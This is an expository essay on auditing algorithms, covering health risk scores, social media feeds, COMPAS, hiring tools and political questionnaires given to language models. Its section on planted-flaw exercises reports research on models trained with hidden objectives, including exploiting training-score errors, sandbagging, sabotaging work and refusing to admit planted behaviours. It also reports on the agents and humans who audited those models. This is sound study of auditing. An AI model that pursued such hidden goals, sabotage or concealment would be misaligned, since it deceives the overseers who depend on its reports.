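The health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons such as difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors treating Black patients differently. The algorithm learned this pattern from the claims, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to receive the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions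 and White patients 3.8.

The algorithm worked well by the standard its developer had set. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. More accurate predictions of cost would not have removed the bias, because the gap in spending was real.

Comparing selection rates would have been misleading here. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, which gives White patients an impact ratio of about 0.63. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. It selected them more often because they were sicker, but still far less often than their health warranted.

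Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the algorithm should have selected. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side were equally sick. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That overstates what a new model could do, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no model can predict perfectly.

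The researchers also trained new models on the same data, and these results better indicate what a developer could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at identifying expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by predicted cost.

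Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health. This cut one measure of the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. Later researchers have tried to catch the same mistake before anyone builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit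 Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible prediction targets using a small sample. According to the paper, 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, were enough to identify the target that led to the least bias.

### Search results and social media feeds

Distortion is harder to judge than discrimination because auditors rarely have an undistorted version to compare with. Many early audits looked for political slant in Google's search results. Several found a slight left lean, which had more than one possible explanation. In one audit that Bandy describes, the news items leaned slightly left, but Google's ranking moved the average result slightly to the right, so the slant may have come from the articles available. Another audit found virtually no difference between the sources Google returned for Democratic and Republican candidates.

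Researchers also looked for "echo chambers", in which personalised results keep showing people what they already believe, and mostly did not find them. A study of 350 Dutch users and 27 social and political queries found no substantial differences caused by personalisation. Audits did find that a few publishers received much of the attention. Three sources supplied 45% of the "Trending Stories" in Apple News, and three supplied 35% of the stories that Google News recommended. Whether this counts as distortion depends on what readers would see otherwise. Three reliable outlets might serve a reader better than thirty poor ones, though local papers lose traffic either way.

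These audits measured what a platform shows people, not how it affects their opinions. Field experiments test that effect by changing real users' feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

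Two recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects, and neither needed the company's cooperation. In one, published in *Science* in November 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved those posts down for some participants and up for others. After about a week, those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compared this shift with about three years of change in the US population.

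The experiment is good evidence that the order of a feed can affect hostility in the short term, but it tested the researchers' own changes to X's algorithm, not the effect of the algorithm itself. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an audit. In 2023 its researchers randomly assigned almost 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other side did not change significantly.

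Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers argued that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. If this is right, it may also help explain the null result at Meta, where participants had already used the algorithmic feed for years. An experiment that turns an algorithm off measures how much of its influence is reversible, and may miss influence that persists after the switch. The results for X date from 2023, and the company has since changed its algorithm.

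### Content and personal information

Auditing for exploitation requires judging what counts as inappropriate use, most clearly with personal information. Datta and colleagues (2015) had automated browsers visit websites about substance abuse. Google then showed those browsers different ads, but the page where users could see what Google had inferred about them did not mention the subject. An outside test was enough to show that the disclosure was incomplete. Cabañas and colleagues (2018) found that Facebook let advertisers target people by interests such as "homosexuality" and "Judaism", which European law treats as sensitive. Meta removed many such options in 2022.

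It is more debatable whether using other people's content is exploitation. Another audit that Bandy includes found Wikipedia in 81% of Google results pages for trending searches and 90% of those for controversial topics. Google plainly benefits from Wikipedia volunteers' work, but they publish under a licence that allows reuse, and readers who click through may become contributors. A high percentage alone is therefore weak evidence of exploitation.

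### Wrong predictions and Amsterdam's welfare model

The data that advertisers use to target people is often wrong. Venkatadri and colleagues (2019) asked 183 users to check what data brokers had recorded about them, and the users rated 40% of the attributes as not at all accurate. The brokers had listed some unemployed people as corporate executives. These errors mainly harm the advertisers who pay for the data, and some users may be glad of them.

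Matthews and colleagues (2019) examined the code of a program used in criminal justice in New York City to estimate whether a person's DNA was part of a mixed sample, and found that a supposedly minor change made the program discard more of the data. Bandy reports that the altered version excluded more people who had contributed to a sample and included more who had not.

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model shows how hard it can be to correct such errors. Guo, Geiger and Braun described it in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted software to flag benefit applications that might contain errors or fraud, so that staff could investigate them. The developers drew on past investigations and left nationality, gender and age out of the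 model's inputs.

The developers had left nationality out of the model, but they still tested it for bias before using it. The share of people wrongly flagged, meaning selected although their applications were in order, was higher among those who were not Dutch nationals or had a migration background. Leaving nationality out had not solved the problem because other facts about an applicant can carry some of the same information. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others when the model learned. In new tests, the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants largely disappeared.

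In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on real applications. The model was now biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others and women more often than men. It was also no better than the city's staff at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Reweighting balances a model on the cases in the training data. Amsterdam's data came from people whom staff had already decided to investigate, who may differ from applicants in general. A correction that fits the first group can be too strong for the second. This may explain the reversal, but a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in each group, so some of the change could be chance. Either way, the tests before the pilot did not predict how the model would treat real applicants. Amsterdam deserves credit for running the pilot and for ending the project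 when the pilot failed.

### Faults in the model and faults in the goal

The errors reported in *Gender Shades* and those in the New York DNA program were faults in the model. Each task had a correct answer, and the software got it wrong too often, or more often for some groups than for others. Better data or better code can fix such faults, and an auditor can check the repair by repeating the test. Fixing them does not make the task worth doing, since police can use even a perfectly accurate face-matching system for surveillance that many people would reject.

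The health algorithm had a different fault. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrote that it was "competently predicting the wrong thing". The same could be said of the software that delivered the ad for science careers, which bought views cheaply, as it was meant to. X's feed may be another example if it promotes political activists because their posts keep people reading, but the experiments did not establish why it promotes them. An auditor who judges such a system by its developer's goal will pass it. To correct the fault, someone has to choose a different goal and accept the drawbacks, such as less precise budgeting, more expensive advertising or less time spent on the site.

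Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who chose the goal, what alternatives they considered, and who can challenge the choice. To answer those questions, auditors need contextual access and a defensible alternative for comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues could make a strong case because they had medical records that measured illness separately from cost. Amsterdam had no equally good measure of which applicants deserved investigation, because its records covered only the people staff had chosen to investigate. Testers could measure a fault in its model, but the faulty records also limited what anyone could know about the goal.

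## How auditors' expectations shape what they find

Most algorithm audits begin with a suspicion. According to *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021), Latanya Sweeney started testing Google's ads after an ordinary search linked her name with an arrest record. Her tests confirmed her suspicion. But suspicion can mislead an auditor through confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and report evidence in ways that favour what one already believes.

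An auditor's expectations can affect which system and question they choose, how they design the test, how they analyze the results and whether they publish, and some of these effects do more damage than others. An auditor who expects a hiring tool to disadvantage women does nothing wrong by testing for it. But if the first test finds no gap, and the auditor then divides the applicants by age, job and region until some group of women comes out behind, that result is much weaker evidence of bias than a gap in the first test would have been.

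### Which systems and questions auditors choose

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary users' own experience of bias strongly influenced where they looked for harmful behaviour in software and how they interpreted the results. Of the 23 users in the study, 22 already held beliefs about harmful algorithms. The users searched Google Images while thinking aloud, then spent two weeks keeping diaries of possible harms they came across online. Some later met in groups to discuss them. The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. One participant searched for "pretty ear piercings" and saw only white women. Another complained that a search for "engineers" returned mostly civil engineers.

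This is good evidence of where suspicions come from, but weak evidence of how often they are right. The researchers asked only for possible harms and paid $5 per report, up to $30, so participants had no reason to record a search that turned up nothing wrong. Only 84 of the reports gave any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was responsible. None of the volunteers described themselves as very conservative, and half as many men as women took part, although the researchers invited every man who filled in the form. Different volunteers would probably have looked for different things.

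Professional researchers also tend to study the same platforms, countries and languages. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms. Google Search featured in 67 of them and YouTube in 31, but Instagram in only two. A hundred covered the United States, and 24 covered Germany, the next most common country. English was the language of 132 studies. Five used Mandarin Chinese, which has about 1.1 billion speakers, and none focused on Hindi. Of the 46 studies that examined particular groups of people, 38 looked at gender and three at religion. The reviewers searched mainly for papers in English, but they also searched in six other languages and found no empirical audits in those.

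Some of this clustering probably reflects auditors' expectations. Researchers in the United States look for the kinds of discrimination that Americans argue about, and 11 of the 17 studies that examined race dealt only with the United States. The gaps matter because a finding from one country may not hold in another. Even if a platform uses the same ranking algorithm everywhere, it has different material to rank in each language.

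Convenience and legal risk may influence which systems get audited as much as auditors' expectations do. Anyone can send queries to Google, but outsiders usually can't test a bank's lending model or a government's visa software. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, describe how risk affects the choice among systems that outsiders can reach. Platforms often forbid automated data collection in their terms of service, and university lawyers have little to gain from approving it. If a company sues, a tenured professor can usually count on the university's legal department, but a junior researcher on a short contract often can't, and so may choose a safer subject. This is plausible, but the evidence is largely the experience of the three researchers and their colleagues, and nobody has counted the audits that researchers were too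 worried to start.

### Questionnaires that force an answer

Expectations do more harm when auditors use a test that presupposes what they should be checking. Many researchers have measured the politics of language models with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each statement, the respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on one scale from economic left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian.

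In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of the studies used prompts written to make the model pick one of the test's four answers. When Röttger and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 without that pressure, five of them, including all four versions of GPT, never or almost never picked an answer. The model that picked one most often did so for about three statements in four. Of 100 sampled replies that did not fit the format, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

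A researcher who forces a model to choose between the answers on a political questionnaire will almost always find that it has a political position, because the questionnaire cannot record a refusal to take one. This biases the audit towards concluding that the model takes sides, though not towards either the left or the right.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of the statements, it scored −3.2 on the economic scale and −4.4 on the social one, where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. When they asked how it "perceives" the same statements, it scored −1.5 and −1.9. That gap is larger than the one between where the test placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. They also asked for longer pieces, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice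 version and mostly disagreed in the longer pieces. It never changed in the opposite direction, which suggests that the multiple-choice format produced some of the agreement.

Still, GPT-3.5 and the other model in the wording experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. Researchers who expected a left lean were therefore right about the direction of the models' forced answers. They had much less basis for saying how strong the lean was or whether it would appear in ordinary use.

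Newer studies have kept the questionnaire but used it more carefully. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced choice by citing research in which models leaned the same way across several questionnaires, but that agreement is weak reassurance if all the questionnaires force a choice. The study sensibly limits its conclusions to positions on this test. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) presents the answers in both orders and averages the results, and its baseline model still comes out left-libertarian. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options instead of a written reply, so the model has no way to decline. This is less of a problem in that study than in most, because it measures how further training moves a model's position, and a flaw in the questionnaire should affect the scores before and after training in roughly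 the same way.

### Twenty chances to find a disparity

A well-designed test can also mislead if the auditor runs it many times and reports only the striking results. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons between groups of applicants to a fair hiring tool, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with about 40% for the ten checks considered earlier.

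Suppose an auditor runs the 20 comparisons on 1,000 biased tools and 1,000 fair ones, and they show a disparity in 95% of the biased tools. The auditor would report disparities in 950 biased tools and about 640 fair ones, so a reported disparity would raise the chance that a tool is biased from 50% to only about 60%.

Now suppose the auditor chooses one comparison in advance, with an 80% chance of detecting bias if it exists (80% power). This auditor would report 800 biased tools and 50 fair ones, so about 94% of the reports would be right. The single test misses more of the biased tools, but any disparity it finds is much stronger evidence of bias.

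An auditor can keep all 20 comparisons by requiring stronger evidence for each. Cutting the accepted risk of a false alarm from 5% to 0.25% per comparison brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but lowers statistical power. A comparison that had an 80% chance of detecting a certain bias would now have only about a 41% chance, and the auditor would need nearly twice as much data to get back to 80%.

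Real comparisons often overlap, since the same applicant may count as a woman, as someone over 50 and as a candidate for a particular job. This usually makes the overall risk lower than 64%. A larger problem is that readers rarely know how many comparisons an auditor made. There is little direct evidence that auditors search through results for a disparity, but the studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed did not rule it out. Only three of the 12 checked whether their results held when they changed the test in some way, and eight did not report the settings used to generate the models' answers.

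### Twitter's cropped photographs

In 2020, Twitter showed large photographs as cropped previews. Its software predicted how likely people were to look at each part of an image (its saliency) and placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. That September, users posted pictures containing a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person and reported that the preview kept the lighter-skinned one. Users also complained that year that the software cropped pictures to women's bodies instead of their faces. The company's researchers later tested both accusations.

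Because single examples couldn't settle the matter, one user ran 92 trials using photographs with plain white backgrounds from a research collection. The software favoured Black faces in this test.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), who worked at Twitter, tested both accusations in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They collected photographs of celebrities whose race and sex were recorded, joined random pairs side by side, and noted which person had the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pairing of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If the software favoured neither group in a pairing, each would have the highest-scoring point about half the time.

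The software clearly favoured women over men and, by a smaller margin, white people over Black people. When a white woman appeared beside a Black man, the software chose her 63.5% of the time. In this test, the users who complained about race were right about the direction of the gap, but anyone who expected the software to prefer men was wrong.

The racial gap depended on how the researchers ran the test. When they scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. Yee and colleagues speculate that the software responded to contrast. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. Contrast would also explain why the user's 92 trials on white backgrounds favoured Black faces.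 In a footnote, the researchers add that the software preferred the few Asian people in their collection to both white and Black people about 60% of the time. A preference for lighter skin alone would not predict that result.

Yee and colleagues report a margin of error of ±1 percentage point, based on the number of random pairings. But they had only 213 photographs of white women, so each appeared about 47 times in a set of 10,000 pairs. A rough calculation that counts each photograph once gives a margin of four or five points for the comparison of white women with Black women. The one-point margin is correct for this collection of celebrity photographs but too narrow for photographs in general.

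Yee and colleagues found little support for the accusation about women's bodies. They chose 100 photographs of women and 100 of men that were likely to show more than a face. At most three crops in each group missed the head, because something else, such as the number on a sports shirt, had scored higher. The pattern was similar for both sexes. The users' examples may well have been real, but a few pictures of women can't show that the software treats men differently. The researchers call their check preliminary, and a hundred photographs per sex are too few to rule out a small difference.

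Twitter had an interest in clearing itself, so it helps that Yee and colleagues published their code and a method for rebuilding the photo collection. They also recommended that the company abandon this kind of cropping regardless of the results, because users should decide how a picture presents them.

Later accounts have tended to repeat the original suspicion and leave out the complications. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) write in *Making Algorithms Public* that a viral tweet "showed it disproportionately cropped out Black faces", although no single tweet could show that.

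### Which results reach the public

Expectations can distort the public record even when every auditor is careful. Suppose 20 teams each run one test on the same fair system, and only teams that find a disparity publish. There is again a 64% chance that at least one false alarm is published, and readers won't know about the tests that found nothing.

It is hard to tell how often this happens, because unpublished audits leave little trace. Some null results do get published. Researchers who looked for echo chambers in Google's results mostly reported finding none, and Yee and colleagues published their result on women's bodies.

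Companies can distort the record in the opposite direction. Meta used the threat of legal action to press the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch to shut down a study of Instagram, according to Urman and colleagues' paper on legal risk. Companies can also keep awkward subjects out of audits they commission. Geiger and colleagues report that HireVue, an applicant-screening firm, did not let its auditors cover its most controversial features, including facial analysis. The published record may therefore overstate problems in systems that outsiders can test freely and understate them in systems whose owners control access.

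### Suspicion as knowledge

Many auditors would object that their expectations are a form of knowledge. Software doesn't harm people at random, and someone who has met discrimination elsewhere has good reason to look for it in an algorithm. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months reducing racial and gender bias in software that writes captions for images. After the release, users pointed out that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The team had concentrated on the biases it expected, and a Muslim or Jewish tester might have found the mislabelling in minutes.

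The earlier arithmetic supports this objection. A disparity found by the single test with 80% power indicates real bias 94% of the time when half of all tools are biased, but only 64% of the time when one in ten is. An auditor who knows where harm is likely will therefore be right more often with the same test. But expertise doesn't make up for running 20 comparisons. With one tool in ten biased, the findings of the auditor who ran them would be right only about 14% of the time.

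Geiger and colleagues argue that deciding what an audit covers is always a political choice, and that an audit can succeed by opening a debate even if it settles nothing. *Gender Shades*, for example, measured how accurately software classified different faces, while critics of policing asked whether the police should use face analysis at all. If the choice of question is political, it makes little sense to demand that auditors have no view of the system they examine, just as courts don't expect plaintiffs to be neutral.

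This argument convincingly defends choosing a question with a particular harm in mind, but it does not excuse a test that would have given the same result if the system had been harmless. A plaintiff can be partisan, but the evidence still has to distinguish a guilty defendant from an innocent one. It is more useful to ask whether a test could have come out the other way than whether the auditor was neutral.

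*Gender Shades* passes this test, because the software could have been equally accurate for everyone. Geiger and colleagues report that when Gebru and others retested the same systems two years later, they found no significant differences by sex or skin colour. Yee and colleagues' experiments could also have supported or contradicted the accusations they tested, and they did not support one of the two. A forced-choice questionnaire can separate left from right, but it is a poor test of whether a model takes political sides at all. The diaries that DeVos and colleagues collected can't show how common harmful behaviour is, because they had no place to record harmless results. They are still a good source of ideas for others to test.

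### Committing to a test and looking beyond it

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the data and the planned analysis before seeing any results. It prevents an auditor from making 20 comparisons and presenting one as the original plan. It can't fix a bad question or the faults of a forced-choice questionnaire. A public plan might also warn the company being audited, but an outside auditor can avoid this by depositing a dated plan privately and releasing it with the results.

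A control comparison repeats the analysis where the auditor should find nothing. For a hiring tool, the auditor could shuffle the applicants' gender labels, run all 20 comparisons again, and repeat this many times. Any disparities in the shuffled data are false alarms, so their number shows how easily the method produces them. This takes very little effort and, unlike preregistration, is still possible after the auditor has seen the data. However, it only guards against chance and will not reveal whether the original records are unrepresentative.

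Auditors can also work with people who doubt that the suspected problem exists. The two sides would agree beforehand on the test and on what each result would mean. The manufacturer of the health algorithm did something similar after the fact when it repeated the analysis on its own, larger set of patients and confirmed the bias. This was more persuasive than another study by people who already believed in the problem would have been. The arrangement has risks if the sceptic is also the company being audited, as the dispute over the pymetrics study showed. That company should have a say in the method but no veto over publication.

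These three remedies make a finding more reliable, but they don't help an auditor notice a problem that nobody has thought of. Open-ended search works better for that. When Yee and colleagues studied Twitter's cropping software, they compared results only by race and sex. Geiger and colleagues report that participants in Twitter's 2021 bias bounty later found the software was also biased against images of people who were elderly, disabled or heavy, and against images with Arabic script.

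People in an open search may try hundreds of ideas, so they need to test what they find again on new data. An auditor with enough records can split them in half at the start, search the first half freely, and use the second half to test only the most promising finding. The search then doesn't make the test result less credible, although each half gives less precise results than the full set would.

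### Finding flaws that someone planted

There is little evidence on how much these remedies improve algorithm audits, partly because usually nobody knows what an audit should have found. Planted-flaw exercises avoid this problem because the organisers put a known fault into a system, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the scoring system used in its training, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the objective (also reported in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The fourth had only black-box access and failed. One failed team is weak evidence that access made the difference, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds support. It reports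 that when Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to solving it.

The exercise did not include a clean model, so a team that expected to find a fault was bound to be right that there was one. To learn how often auditors wrongly flag clean models, the organisers have to include some. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three among its five models, and an expert team flagged all three and classified only one of the five correctly.

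An easier exercise had a better result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and added two clean models. An AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. The auditor could not fully clear the clean models because they also misbehaved at times, and noted some warning signs that would have called for more work in a real audit.

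The agent did worse without the human. Its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but that evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of conversations. The human found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Organisers can run the same exercise with AI agents hundreds of times, whereas a human team can take part only once because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that a single agent solved the Marks exercise 13% of the time, and that agents struggled with "fixating on early hypotheses". Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. This suggests that human auditors might also do better by working separately before comparing notes. A different Anthropic agent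 found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious-looking conversations that a person had to check.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested agents on a larger scale, using 56 models they had built. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit to it. An agent that could only chat with a model found the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time. The most successful tool, which used a second model to write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for looking inside the model did less well, and were on average worse than chatting alone on the models most strongly trained not to confess. More access may not improve an audit if the auditor can't separate useful evidence from noise.

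Some tools misled the agents. One was meant to make a model more honest by altering its internal activity. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, the agents pursued these false leads, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Other agents could read summaries of conversations that a separate auditing program had already held with the model. Those that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents without summaries. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which agents without summaries almost never raised. An agent has no reputation or cause to defend, so an early suggestion can be enough to cause this kind of error even when the auditor has no such motive.

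These success rates probably understate what agents can do now, because the investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But the scoring was generous, because each agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, with no penalty for the false accusations. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the main results are informative about detection but show almost nothing about how often an agent would accuse a clean model.

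A regulator could run the same kind of exercise for more ordinary audits. For example, it could send every firm that audits hiring tools the same ten sets of applicant records, some with planted bias, and publish how many of the biased and unbiased sets each firm classified correctly. Employers choosing an auditor would then know which firms miss bias and which report it where there is none.

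## How the choice of measure and unit changes the result

Two auditors can analyse the same records correctly and still disagree about whether a system is fair, because they use different measures of fairness or apply the same measure to different groupings of the records. The best-known dispute over measures began in 2016 and was about COMPAS, commercial software that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend.

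### The COMPAS dispute

Broward County, Florida, mainly used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial. The software gave each defendant a score from 1 to 10, labelled low risk (1–4), medium risk (5–7) or high risk (8–10). ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. They counted a defendant as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, and they treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. These were the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

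| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those scored medium or high (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

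ProPublica compared error rates by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high COMPAS score, and ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe (now equivant), which developed COMPAS, compared predictive values. A medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and the company rejected the charge of bias in its *Response to ProPublica*.

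ProPublica made a mistake in its data, but this does not explain the disagreement. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the two-year data set contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The excess hardly affects the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only from people who did. It does affect predictive values. If the error rates stay the same, correcting the mistake lowers the share of all medium- and high-scoring defendants who reoffended from 61% to about 52%.

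### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both sides' findings using ProPublica's data. She also proved that a tool with equal predictive values for two groups cannot have equal error rates as well if the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend
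- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged people who reoffend
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate:

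FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 600 people reoffend. The tool flags 390 of them, along with 260 of the 600 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group the base rate is 0.4, so 480 people reoffend. The tool flags 312 of them, along with 208 of the 720 who do not, a false positive rate of 29%. In both groups 60% of the people flagged reoffend, but a person who does not reoffend is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

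The tool could lower the first group's false positive rate to 29% and keep its positive predictive value at 0.6, but only by missing 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. A court could use a different cut-off for each race, but it would then treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

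The proof partly weakens ProPublica's case, because some gap in error rates was unavoidable once COMPAS had similar predictive values for both groups. The gap alone therefore does not show that the software exaggerated Black defendants' risk. It does show that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants were more likely to face the consequences of a high score. Some critics also argued that ProPublica should have counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, but Chouldechova found that a large gap remained with that cut-off.

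Both sides also relied on police and jail records. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, those records exaggerate the difference in reoffending. Equal predictive values would then conceal a bias against Black defendants, much as accurate cost predictions concealed the bias in the health algorithm.

### Pooled and separate results

The unit of analysis, the level at which an auditor computes results, can matter as much as the measure. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. A screening tool selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women for the first job, and 40% of the men and 60% of the women for the second. When the results for both jobs are pooled, the tool selects 50% of each sex, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But in each job, one sex has an impact ratio of 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold.

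Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool selects 60% of applicants for the first job and 20% for the second, regardless of sex. If 300 men and 100 women apply for the first, and 100 men and 300 women for the second, it selects 50% of the men overall and 30% of the women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.6 because more women applied for the job that was harder to get.

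### The pymetrics studies

The company pymetrics sold employers a screening service based on computer games. For each position, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of other players, and recommended applicants who played like the employees. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data agreement gave pymetrics no power to edit or veto the research.

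Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore about 0.90, and the pooled ratios for all groups were above 0.8.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. To check significance they used a *z*-test, which compares the gap in selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

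*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *n*₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the most selected group, *s*₂ and *n*₂ are the same figures for the group being compared with it, and *r* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A gap counts as significant if *z* is at least 1.96. In the first job of the two-job example, *z* is 0.2/√(0.25 × 0.02), or about 2.8, so the gap is significant. For the earlier gap between 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, *z* is only about 1.4.

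Of the 772 positions with enough applicants of known race to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. Some of these could be false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate, about 39 would have failed even if all 772 models had been fair. The number of chance failures could be somewhat higher, because Black applicants are always compared with whichever group happened to do best.

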